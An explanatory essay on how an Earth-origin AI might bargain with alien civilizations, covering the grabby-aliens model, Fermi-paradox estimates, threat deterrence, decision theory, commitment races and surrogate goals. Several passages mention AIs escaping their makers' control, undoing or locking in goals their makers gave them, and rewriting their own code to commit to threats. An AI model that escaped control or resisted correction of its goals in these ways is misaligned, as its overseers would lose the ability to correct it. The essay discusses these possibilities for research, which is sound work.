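# How an AI from Earth should be disposed to bargain with alien civilizations

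## Who might meet whom, and what there would be to bargain over

An artificial intelligence built on Earth, or something descended from it, may one day spread through space and reach territory that another civilization already holds. That civilization would have arisen independently, would probably want different things, and might be equally capable. The AI could fight, give way, insist on more than half of what is in dispute, or look for a settlement, and its choice will depend on habits it acquired long before. An agent's *bargaining disposition* is its stable tendency in how it makes demands, answers threats and accepts compromises. Work on which disposition an AI ought to have draws on game theory, cosmology and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so the cosmological part consists of models and arguments.

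The party that arrives would more likely be an AI than a crew of humans. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a ship at half the speed of light would take about five million years to get there, more than fifteen times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Software can wait out such a trip, copy itself at the far end and check each copy against the original, while biological travelers would have to keep a whole society on course. An AI could also reach the frontier by escaping its makers' control and expanding on its own account. Because of this risk, Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) suggests giving early AI systems an active desire not to colonize space, which their makers could remove once the systems reliably accept correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) allows for both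 a superintelligent civilization that humanity turns into and independent superintelligent AIs that come out of it.

### When a meeting might come

Most estimates of the date derive from the grabby-aliens model. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines a grabby civilization as one that expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and lasts until another such civilization displaces it. Nothing like humanity can arise inside its territory. The paper estimates each of the model's three inputs from facts about Earth's history and the night sky.

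One input is how the chance of advanced life grows with time. To get from dead matter to a technological species, life has to pass through several "hard steps", transitions that would ordinarily take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* of them, the chance of finishing them all by time *T* rises as *T* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. Earth's timetable gives a rough value for *n*. On a planet where life finishes all the steps in time, the length of each step and the time left over at the end both average *T*/(*n* + 1), however difficult the individual steps were. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain for complex life, which points to roughly four steps; life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which points to more than twelve. Hanson and his co-authors settle on six,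 with 3 to 12 as the plausible range; two data points from a single planet don't support a narrower one.

The team estimates another input, how often grabby civilizations arise, by using humanity's own date as a sample. If humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within the next ten million years, and its place in space and time isn't special, then its date of 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is roughly a random draw from the dates when grabby civilizations arise, even if humanity never expands.

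The remaining input is the speed of expansion, which the team infers from the fact that astronomers see no alien territories. When a typical grabby civilization is born, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe. If they spread slowly, many of their territories would be visible from Earth, and most of those would look larger than the full moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, the light from a territory arrives only shortly before the civilization does, so the civilization has already taken most of the places from which one could see it. Speeds below about a third of lightspeed therefore fit the evidence badly, and the team concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

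The argument for grabby civilizations is that humanity looks early. Many stars will last hundreds or thousands of times longer than the Sun, and the power law makes advanced life much more likely on planets with more time. Unless *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Grabby civilizations would explain why we are early, because once they have filled the universe, no later civilization could find itself in an empty one.

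From these inputs Hanson and colleagues simulate how long a new grabby civilization expands before its descendants first meet another. Their summary is 200 million to 2 billion years. The spread in two of their scenarios looks like this:

| Share of civilizations that have met another | Half of lightspeed, *n* = 6 | Three quarters of lightspeed, *n* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
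| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 0.9 billion years |

By then each party would be enormous. The team expects a grabby civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, assuming neighbors stop where they meet and keep what they hold. The counterpart would almost certainly be another expander, since quiet civilizations are scarce in this model. With *n* at six, they must outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one before even one is likely ever to have existed in the Milky Way. Two expanders that meet after hundreds of millions of years have had plenty of time to learn whatever physics allows, so their technology would probably be about equal. Their sizes are less likely to match, because the civilizations that start earliest tend to hold the most.

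By design, the model does not cover what happens when the two sides meet. They might fight over territory or keep a peaceful border, and the estimates would be the same either way.

The model's weak point is its reasoning from humanity's own position. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook (2022) rebuilt the model with wide uncertainty over the inputs and found that the result depends on which of two rules one uses for this reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, one reasons as if drawn at random from all possible observers, which favors worlds containing many beings in humanity's situation. Cook's calculation then makes it almost certain that there are grabby civilizations in humanity's future light cone, the region that anything leaving Earth now could ever affect. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as if drawn only from observers who actually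 exist in some chosen group, and the calculation gives about 85% confidence that there are no grabby civilizations in that region. This second result reverses if planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life.

Hanson's paper implicitly uses the second rule and still infers aliens, so Hanson and Cook disagree. Cook objects that the paper compares humanity with two different groups. It infers the number of hard steps partly from the time Earth has left, which treats Earth as typical of planets with Earth's lifespan, and then estimates when grabby civilizations arise by treating humanity as typical of all civilizations. After Hanson replied, Cook conceded that his starting assumptions about the number of steps had been naive, but he stood by the objection. He also ran a simplified calculation in which the deadline effect appears but is too weak to outweigh a more mundane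 explanation, that planets of long-lived stars are mostly barren. The objection looks right, and it substantially weakens the paper's claim that human earliness reveals aliens. It does less damage to the conditional claim that *if* expanding civilizations are common, they meet after hundreds of millions of years.

There are other doubts. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds a grabby universe in tension with the Cosmological Principle, the working assumption that no region of the universe is special on large scales, because humanity would have to be in a pocket that expanding civilizations have not reached. The estimated dates also depend heavily on the inputs. In one of Cook's sample worlds, a volume the size of the observable universe produces about 7,000 grabby civilizations, and the first becomes visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years. In another, it produces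 about 150, and the first becomes visible in 20 billion years. Even in the first world, the chance that light from any of them reaches Earth within the next century is one in twenty million.

### The case that nobody is within reach

The opposing view starts from the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy should be full of intelligent life and the absence of any sign of it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attribute this conflict to the way researchers usually use the Drake equation. The equation multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of planets with life and the lifespan of civilizations, and researchers usually enter a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little anyone knows.

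"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance that a star hosts a civilization is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average, 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold a hundred civilizations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, and this is repeated many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the draws. A few very low factors are enough to make the product tiny, and using only the averages excludes that possibility.

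Nobody knows how often life starts on a suitable planet, even to within dozens of orders of magnitude. With distributions that reflect this, Sandberg and colleagues get a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe, before counting our failure to detect aliens as evidence. Counting it raises the figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on which evidence is used. The lack of radio signals from nearby stars barely changes the estimates, while the lack of any sign that someone has settled the galaxy raises them a great deal.

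The strength of that last observation as evidence is open to dispute. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machine-run expansion may leave only a faint signature, in which case an empty-looking sky rules out little besides conspicuous empires. The more likely we are to miss signs of settlement, the further the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls back from 85% towards 38%. Radio silence is weaker evidence still. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) simulate the chance that Earth would have received an alien signal during its space age. Even with plentiful habitable planets, the median is below 0.42, and it drops below 0.06 if life elsewhere takes about as long to develop as it did here.

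*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that any estimate of how often civilizations arise has to account for the existence of ours. On this argument, theories that predict far less than one civilization in the observable universe lose credibility. We would then probably not be alone in the observable universe, though it would remain quite possible that we are alone in the galaxy. The argument works only if our own existence counts as evidence even though nobody could have observed the alternative. Telescopes can't settle whether it does, and Cook's two rules differ on a closely related question.

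Because space is expanding, a ship leaving today could reach only about a twentieth of the volume of the observable universe, so the chance that humanity has no one to meet is higher than the chance that it is alone in everything astronomers can see. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, has said he thinks it more likely than not that humanity is alone in the region it can affect, but calls the alternative "quite a plausible possibility". Riché quotes this remark alongside one by the philosopher William MacAskill, who holds that one could reasonably put the chance that aliens will settle the star systems humanity would otherwise have settled at 90%. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) expects that without humanity aliens would occupy 30 to 95% of space on average, though he has little confidence in the finer detail of his estimates. Bostrom, whose view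 is closer to Ord's, writes that the observable universe is large enough that it might contain other civilizations, but that it is "very far from certain that it does so, and arguably not even likely".

Neighboring civilizations might also exist but never arrive. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers the possibility that technology runs into limits everywhere and that these limits sap the motive to explore.

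Informed people put the probability of a meeting anywhere from rather low to nearly certain, mostly because they disagree about philosophy rather than data. They hardly disagree about timing, and no estimate here makes contact likely in the next few thousand years. Whoever shapes the AI's dispositions will therefore almost certainly do it without having seen an alien.

### Contact, influence and prediction

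A physical meeting is only one of the ways in which two civilizations could affect each other.

*Direct contact* is the case the grabby-aliens model describes: the frontiers of two expanding civilizations meet, and the parties can talk, trade or fight. Suppose both expanded at half the speed of light for 500 million years before they met. Ignoring the expansion of space, each home galaxy would be 250 million light years behind its frontier, so asking home for instructions and getting an answer would take half a billion years. The machines at the frontier therefore have to decide for themselves, based on dispositions they carried with them, which is why the literature concentrates on dispositions rather than diplomacy.

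*Influence without control* does not require a shared border. In Bostrom's account, one civilization might care about what happens in another's territory, such as how the beings there fare. The second can treat those beings better or worse depending on how it expects the first to behave at home. If the first works this out, it has a reason to adjust its conduct, even though the second has no power over its territory. Bostrom adds that a civilization beyond another's reach today may come within it later, for example by building a superintelligence that joins the older powers, and those powers may then care how it behaved in the meantime.

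In *mutual prediction*, two civilizations that can never exchange a signal might each reason about what the other would choose, and make their own choice depend on the answer. Neither could check what the other actually chose. One version is evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent cooperates with distant strangers because its own choice is evidence of what similar reasoners choose. This is hard for both parties, since each has to predict a mind it has never observed.

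Doubts about neighbors affect some of these routes much more than others. If the reachable universe is empty, direct contact is impossible, but mutual prediction is not, because it requires only that other reasoners exist somewhere. If the universe is infinite, they almost certainly do. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entities' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He can think a host probable while doubting that the observable universe has other inhabitants, because his argument rests on the possibility of reasoners beyond it and on the idea that humanity might live in a simulation.

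### A dispute over 100 galaxies

Two civilizations, A and B, meet and both claim the same 100 galaxies, which is at most a thousandth of what either side owns in Hanson's model. If they go to war, the fighting destroys 20 galaxies, and each side has an even chance of winning the other 80. Both value galaxies linearly, meaning that the hundredth is worth as much to them as the first, so an even chance of getting 80 is worth as much as 40 for certain.

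*Bargaining* is the attempt to agree on an outcome when the parties want different things but would both be better off with some agreement than with none. The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they don't agree, here 40 galaxies apiece. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 leaves both better off than war, so they are bargaining over how to divide the 20 galaxies that war would have destroyed. An even split gives each side ten more galaxies than it could expect from fighting.

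A may want more than ten and announce that it will take 59 galaxies or go to war. This is a *threat*, a declared intention to do something costly to both sides unless the target concedes. If B believes it, B compares the 41 galaxies on offer with the 40 it expects from war, and giving in is slightly better. A can extort only so much this way. If it demanded 65, B would be left with 35 and would rather fight.

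B has reason to doubt the threat. If B refuses and offers an even split, A can either carry out the threat, which is worth 40 galaxies to it, or back down and take 50. Backing down is better for A, and B can work that out. The threat has force only if A has made a *credible commitment*, meaning that it has bound its future conduct in a way B has reason to believe. For example, A might have built its border fleet to attack unless it receives 59 galaxies, with no means of calling it off, and let B inspect the design. B must then choose between accepting 41 galaxies and fighting a war worth 40. If B has built the same kind of fleet, the two demands add up to 118 galaxies when there are only 100 to divide, and war follows although neither side wanted it.

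Five dispositions might change how such a dispute goes. An AI from Earth could refuse to give in to threats, so that A gains nothing by demanding 59 galaxies from it. Its makers could give it a surrogate goal, an added goal that diverts threats from what they value to something harmless to them. It could be open to compromise and more willing than A to accept the even split. It could expand fast, to reach the disputed galaxies first or arrive with the larger fleet. Or it could decline to reason about distant civilizations at all, on the theory that blackmailers have less leverage over an agent that never models them.

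## Refusing to give in to threats

An AI known never to give in would probably receive fewer threats, because carrying out a threat takes resources and gains the threatener nothing unless the target gives in. Some governments already rely on this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never meeting terrorists' ransom demands. Because the government has announced this policy, it would lose credibility by paying, which makes its refusal easier to believe. An AI that adopted the same policy toward alien civilizations would be assuming that they also consider whether a threat will work.

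### When a threat pays

Suppose A can wreck 40 of B's galaxies from a distance, at a cost to itself of 5, and announces that it will do so unless B hands over 10. Let *p* be the probability that B concedes, *g* what A gains from a concession, and *c* what A pays to carry the threat out. A's expected profit is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

With *g* at 10 and *c* at 5, the threshold is one third. If B concedes less often than that, A does better to leave B alone.

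The more a threatener stands to lose, the more likely its target must be to give in for the threat to be worth making. In the border dispute, A could insist on 59 of the 100 galaxies instead of accepting an even split. Compared with the even split, A would gain nine galaxies if B gave in and be ten worse off if they went to war, so the demand is worth making only if B gives in more than 10/19 of the time, or about 53%.

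A target can raise the threshold by promising to retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has an example in which Alice can spend $500 to destroy all of Bob's $10,000 and demands $1,000 not to. The threshold is again one third. If Bob is certain to retaliate by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money, carrying out her threat effectively costs her $2,500, and the threshold rises to 71%. But retaliating costs Bob another $1,000, and weapons built for retaliation can look just like preparations for making threats.

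All of this assumes that A carries out the threat when B refuses, even though A would then do better to back down, as in the border dispute. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture from 1959, treats this as the threatener's basic problem and lists four ways to address it. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. Some threateners really are irrational, and a reputation for refusing does not deter them.

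### The price of refusing

Suppose a share *q* of strangers threaten B regardless of how they expect it to respond, because they are zealous, mistaken, or already committed. A share *r* threaten only when doing so benefits them, and the rest never threaten. B loses 10 galaxies if it concedes and 40 if a threat is carried out.

If B always concedes, both groups threaten it, and it loses an average of 10(*q* + *r*) galaxies per encounter. If B always refuses and everyone knows it, the opportunists make no threats, but the strangers who threaten regardless carry theirs out, and B loses an average of 40*q*. Refusing is better when 40*q* < 10(*q* + *r*), or *q* < *r*/3, which means there are more than three opportunists for every stranger who threatens regardless.

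If *r* is 30% and *q* is 5%, B loses 2 galaxies per encounter by refusing and 3.5 by conceding. If *q* is 15% instead, B loses 6 by refusing and 4.5 by conceding. Nobody knows what *q* and *r* are among alien civilizations, so the formula is mostly useful for working out what a committed refuser has to believe about these values.

The result also depends heavily on the stakes. If the threatened harm is 400 galaxies rather than 40, refusing is better only when *q* is below *r*/39, so a policy that works well against petty extortion could be ruinous against the worst threats. But fixing the demand at 10 favors conceding. A threatener who knows that B always gives in has no reason to stop at 10, since B would hand over 39 to save 40. If every demand rises to 39, refusing is better whenever *q* is below 39*r*. The formula also leaves out repeat visits, which a known conceder should expect, and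 the possibility of several extortionists arriving at once, whom B couldn't all satisfy.

At first contact, the weakest assumption is that strangers know B's policy. Suppose that only a share *v* of the opportunists recognize B as a refuser, while the others expect it to concede and so threaten it. Refusing then does better than conceding only if *q* < *r*(4*v* − 3)/3. When *v* is three quarters or less, refusing can't do better, even if nobody would threaten a known refuser. Human states earn a reputation for refusing by doing it publicly and repeatedly, but two civilizations that have just met have no shared history. B would have to let A inspect its design, and A would have to understand what it saw.

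The calculation also assumes that B values galaxies linearly, that a concession ends the matter, and that *q* and *r* stay the same whatever B does.

### Choosing before the threat arrives

Once A has made a threat, deterrence has already failed, and it is harder to explain why B should refuse. If B is sure that A will carry out the threat, B loses 40 galaxies by refusing and 10 by conceding. According to causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice among philosophers who work on the subject, an agent should compare the consequences of the acts open to it now. On this theory, B should concede, and if A knows that B reasons this way, A will make the threat.

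One answer is that B should choose a policy rather than an act. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent should follow whichever policy looked best before it learned what situation it was in. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced the theory of the same name, under which an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The procedure may affect the world in more than one place, because anyone who predicts the agent accurately is in effect running a copy of it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

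Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two transparent boxes. An agent sees $1,000 in the first and $1 million in the second, and may take both or only the second. A predictor who is right 99% of the time filled the second box only if it expected the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the money is already there. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because if the agent's decision procedure led it to take both, the predictor would almost certainly have left the second box empty. Agents who leave the $1,000 average about $990,000, compared with about $11,000 for those who take both. Likewise, if B's procedure is to refuse threats, an A that predicts B well will rarely make one.

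Refusing doesn't always require a new decision theory. In another of their cases, a homeowner has heard that termites may have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter saying it wrote only because either the house is clean and she will pay it $1,000, or the house has termites and she won't pay. Under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, she should pay, since paying would mean the house is clean. But paying does nothing about termites, and the predictor could keep extracting money from her by sending well-chosen good news. Under both causal and functional decision theory, she should refuse. Any civilization able to predict an AI that reasoned evidentially could extort it in this way.

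In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls some of the theory's recommendations insane. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain you will never face anything like this again. Under the theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and it is too late to choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

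He also allows that an engineer designing an agent faces a different question, namely which decision rule would serve the agent best over its whole lifetime. The builders of an AI are in the engineer's position, and they will almost certainly choose a decision rule long before any alien has threatened anyone. Even builders who accept causal decision theory can therefore have good reason to build an AI that refuses threats, so they don't need to settle the philosophical dispute first. The dispute matters more for whether the refusal lasts, because an AI that reasons causally would see refusing as a mistake as soon as a credible threat arrived, and it would give in unless something bound it to refuse.

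Schwarz's alternative is to change what the agent wants. A vengeful agent that would rather suffer than submit will refuse threats by ordinary causal reasoning. In the example, B would have to consider the humiliation of submitting worse than losing 30 galaxies. This would make its refusal stable, but it would still lose 40 galaxies each time it faced strangers who threatened it anyway, and its makers would have given a very powerful system a desire for revenge.

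Policy-based reasoning supports refusal only where the threat depends on B's policy, and it might not. For example, A may have built its fleet to punish refusal before it learned anything about B, in which case B's policy had no influence on the design. Even perfect mutual prediction doesn't clearly favor the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code. A might see that B never concedes and make no threat, but B might equally see that A always punishes refusal and give in. Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage for B, because A can commit itself and rely on B to notice.

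A may also have no model of B, or only a crude one based on the civilizations it has met before. Or A may punish refusal on principle. Schwarz points out that a sensible engineer wouldn't build an agent that follows functional decision theory if someone is set to punish such agents. He adds that the theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and that nobody has worked out how to do this. This problem is tolerable when the other party is an exact copy, but when an alien has only a crude model of B, it's unclear how much of the alien's behavior depends on B's procedure in the way the theory requires.

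Functional decision theory therefore allows an agent to give in when that is the smaller loss and the threat would come regardless of whether the agent would give in. If B can't tell which kind of stranger it is facing, it has to weigh *q* against *r*, as any other agent would.

Updateless reasoning can restrain threateners too. An agent that asks which policy it would have chosen before knowing whether it would be the threatener or the target may decide never to extort, even when extortion would benefit it. This only works if its choice is correlated closely enough with the choices of others, which is a strong assumption for minds with separate origins.

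### Telling a threat from a tough demand

To refuse threats, B first has to recognize them, and it can't do that from the payoffs alone. In extortion, as in ordinary bargaining, one side gives something up and both end up better off than if the talks had failed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes the two by comparing them with the default, which is what would have happened without the demand. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, whereas an extorter threatens to leave the target worse off than the default unless it gives in. One possible definition of the default is what each party would have done if it were simply maximizing its own utility.

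By this definition, A's demand for 59 galaxies is clearly extortion when the odds in a war are even. A would rather have an even split than a war, so it would only threaten war in the hope that B gives in. Now suppose A has a three-in-four chance of winning the 80 galaxies that survive the fighting. War is then worth 60 galaxies to A, so it would rather fight than accept an even split, even against an opponent that never concedes. If A demands 61, it asks for one galaxy more than it expects from war, and it leaves B with 39 instead of the 20 that B could expect from war. This isn't extortion by the definition, though B may well call it robbery, since B would prefer a default in which nobody starts a war.

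The two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Goldstein lists this disagreement among the standard causes of war in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and expects it to be common between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. It would presumably be worse between two civilizations if neither had ever fought anyone like the other.

Other baselines lead to different judgments. Suppose A demands 59 galaxies. If A's probes reached 65 of the 100 galaxies first, and first arrival confers ownership, A is giving up six. If the baseline is an even split, A is demanding nine too many. Human practice isn't consistent either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that laws punishing people who fail to help in an emergency are technically extortion if the default is what a pure egoist would do, yet most people have reason to support them.

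Humans can often agree on limits because they share what Goldstein calls focal points, similarities so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them. Two human armies, for example, both have cities, civilians and borders that the other can leave alone. Goldstein worries that AI systems might have none of these, which would make it hard for them and humans to agree on limits to a war. Outside war, the same worry applies at least as much to baselines, because civilizations with separate origins would have no common law or history to appeal to, and perhaps no shared idea of what it means to own a galaxy.

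Formal theories of fairness don't remove the difficulty, because there are several of them. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AIs that have each modified themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they fight an all-out war.

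A small change to the border dispute shows how this could happen. Suppose a war would end in stalemate with 40 galaxies each, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, so each side gains 10 galaxies and the split is 50–50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. A could gain at most 20 and B at most 10, so A gains 13.3 and B gains 6.7, a split of 53.3–46.7. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, each asks in good faith for what it considers fair and sees the other as a bully. A war would destroy 20 galaxies, even though the two sides disagree over only 3.3.

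### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. This seems to favor committing to a policy before the other side does. Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences behave as both bullies and cowards: they threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to anyone who has credibly committed. Each therefore wants to be the first to commit to a demand. This contest, called a *commitment race*, can leave both sides bound to incompatible demands.

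In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives a simple example of how a race to lock in demands goes wrong. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems. In the example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same. Their demands then total 120% of the resource, and neither successor can back down, like the two border fleets that each insisted on 59 galaxies.

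The delay might be very short among AIs on Earth, but it could be enormous between civilizations. When two civilizations expand at half the speed of light and meet after 500 million years, as in the earlier example, neither can see any trace of the other from its frontier for the first 333 million years, so any commitment it makes during that time is made without having observed the other.

An agent that adopts a policy of refusing threats is itself taking part in the commitment race. DiGiovanni treats the resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, and Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He also points out that the race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, rather than strictly on which agent commits first in time. A race could therefore also arise between civilizations that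 influence each other only through prediction.

Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent AI could fall into this trap, because it has an incentive to commit early, before doing the thinking that would reveal the mistake. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each does better individually by not waiting. He thinks the relative rarity of threats and damaging fights among people today may not carry over to AIs, because an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, others would find the commitment easier to believe, and some AIs would be harder to retaliate against. An AI might also care little about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He is not certain that this is a big problem.

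*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) took the opposite view, arguing that a superintelligence can resist being influenced by another agent's commitments by making its own before it simulates that agent. Within days the post carried a notice of a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposal keeps a slight overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. That would be useful, because two ideas of fairness may well differ only slightly, as in the 3.3-galaxy example. It wouldn't help much with agents who deliberately demand far more than half.

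No one knows how often commitment races would end this way. But the 60% example shows that intelligence alone is not enough to prevent it, since both AIs may have acted reasonably given what each could see. An expanding civilization has a very long time to think before it meets anyone, but it loses that advantage if its founders have already committed it to a policy.

### Policies that bend

Blanket refusal is easy to state and relatively easy for a stranger to verify, but even in the simple model B can do better. Opportunists make no threats as long as B concedes less than a third of the time, so conceding at random just under a third of the time deters them as well as always refusing does. B then loses about 30 galaxies on average, instead of 40, in each encounter with a stranger who threatens regardless. The table gives B's average loss per encounter, in galaxies, when 30% of strangers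 are opportunists.

| B's policy | *q* = 5% | *q* = 12% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 2.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Concede just under a third of the time | 1.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Always concede | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The same approach works for demands that might be unfair or might only reflect a different idea of fairness. B could accept A's demand for 59 galaxies slightly less than 53% of the time. A then can't expect to gain by asking for more than half, and a sincere disagreement doesn't always end in war. In practice B would need a good margin for error, because it can't be sure how much A would lose by carrying out a threat, and A would need some way to check that B really randomizes.

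B might instead try to concede only to strangers who would have threatened it regardless, and refuse everyone else. In the model, this policy gives B the smallest loss, 10*q*, but it also gives every opportunist a reason to become the kind of stranger B concedes to. An AI that can rewrite its own code could make itself punish refusal unconditionally, which is a very pure form of Ellsberg's first technique. The share *q* would then grow at the expense of *r* until B was conceding to nearly everyone. To prevent this, B would also have to refuse anyone who committed itself this way in order to extort. That requires knowing how A came to be the way it is, which B is unlikely to know at first contact.

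Policies that respond to the other side's commitments have a similar weakness. In the 60% example, each AI could commit to its demand unless it verifies that the other has committed to an incompatible one. DiGiovanni doubts that this reliably solves the problem. Each AI may expect the other to exploit any visible willingness to back down by demanding a lot, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

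A commitment could also stay provisional for a fixed period, so that neither side has to bind itself before seeing what the other intends. The parties might then compete to make the last revision, however, and for civilizations on the scale of the earlier example, the period would have to last hundreds of millions of years. A refusal that B can revise also deters A less, because A can hope to change B's mind.

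The arguments for refusal are strongest when the threatener would have no reason to inflict the harm except to make its target give in. They are much weaker when the two sides are dividing something that both have some claim to. An AI could refuse nearly all threats of the first kind, treat the rest as negotiation, and put off irrevocable commitments until it knew whom it was dealing with. This would keep most of the deterrence with less risk of needless war. Some civilizations would still threaten the AI and carry out their threats, and it could at most make the executed threats less harmful, which is the purpose of a surrogate goal.

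## Surrogate goals and other ways to make failed bargaining less harmful

A surrogate goal changes what a threatener does if the target refuses, but it doesn't stop the threat. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) illustrates this with Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. Alice changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. If all goes well, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over her money, since she now finds the sphere horrendous, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she survives.

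Baumann coined the term, but according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had already proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar as a way to keep a powerful AI from maximizing the opposite of what it ought to value. He thought it would fail because the agent would have reason to undo it. Once Alice truly hates the sphere, threats to create it hurt her, so she may want to delete the new goal or add another surrogate to draw threats away from it.

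Baumann replies that Alice could also give herself a desire to keep her new values. That would work, but it could stop her from changing them later for a good reason nobody has thought of yet. He adds that an updateless agent avoids the problem because it can follow a policy of taking threats about the sphere seriously without changing its values. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later developed the idea of surrogate goals into a formal, more general theory of safe Pareto improvements.

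### How a threat gets deflected

In the earlier case, A demands 10 galaxies from B and threatens to wreck 40 of B's galaxies if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would lose A 5 galaxies. If B concedes half the time and A carries out the threat the other half, B's makers lose 25 galaxies on average and A gains 2.5.

To deflect the threat, the makers pick an event that harms nothing they value and build B to hate it. For example, they could build B to hate A burning up five of its own lifeless galaxies, which would use up exactly as much of A's resources as the real attack would have. That is a better choice than the creation of a single platinum sphere, because a civilization with thousands of galaxies could make one with almost no resources, so A could carry out threats against B with almost no sacrifice. The makers also have to ensure that B gives in to this threat as often as it would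 to the real one, which is half the time, and convince A of all this before A chooses what to threaten.

| | A threatens B's galaxies | A threatens the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' loss if B concedes | 10 | 10 |
| Makers' loss if B refuses | 40 | 0 |
| Makers' average loss | 25 | 5 |
| A's average gain | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A has no reason to prefer either threat, so B's makers should give it a slight reason to choose the surrogate one, for example by letting 4.9 burned galaxies count as much as 5. The result is an improvement only by the makers' standards. By B's new values, the average loss is still 25, which is why B keeps conceding.

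B doesn't strictly need a new desire. DiGiovanni shows that B only has to be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one that would hurt the threatener slightly more to carry out, a property he calls concession equivalence. An AI could follow this as a rule without caring in any deeper sense about burned galaxies.

The remaining loss of 5 galaxies comes from concessions, which a surrogate goal doesn't prevent. A still gains from extortion and may grow stronger through it. But the makers can combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusal. In the last section, a B that always refused lost 40 galaxies to every stranger who threatened it anyway. If those strangers accept the surrogate as a target, the makers lose nothing. This works only with strangers who choose their target after learning about B. A fleet that A built long ago to wreck galaxies will still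 wreck them, and so will a stranger who wants B's makers to suffer.

### What makes a good surrogate

The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere when nobody is making threats. An AI that hated all platinum might waste effort confiscating it, so the hated event should be rare. Another option is a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, but then B has to distinguish threats from tough bargaining, which is as hard as it was for a policy of refusal.

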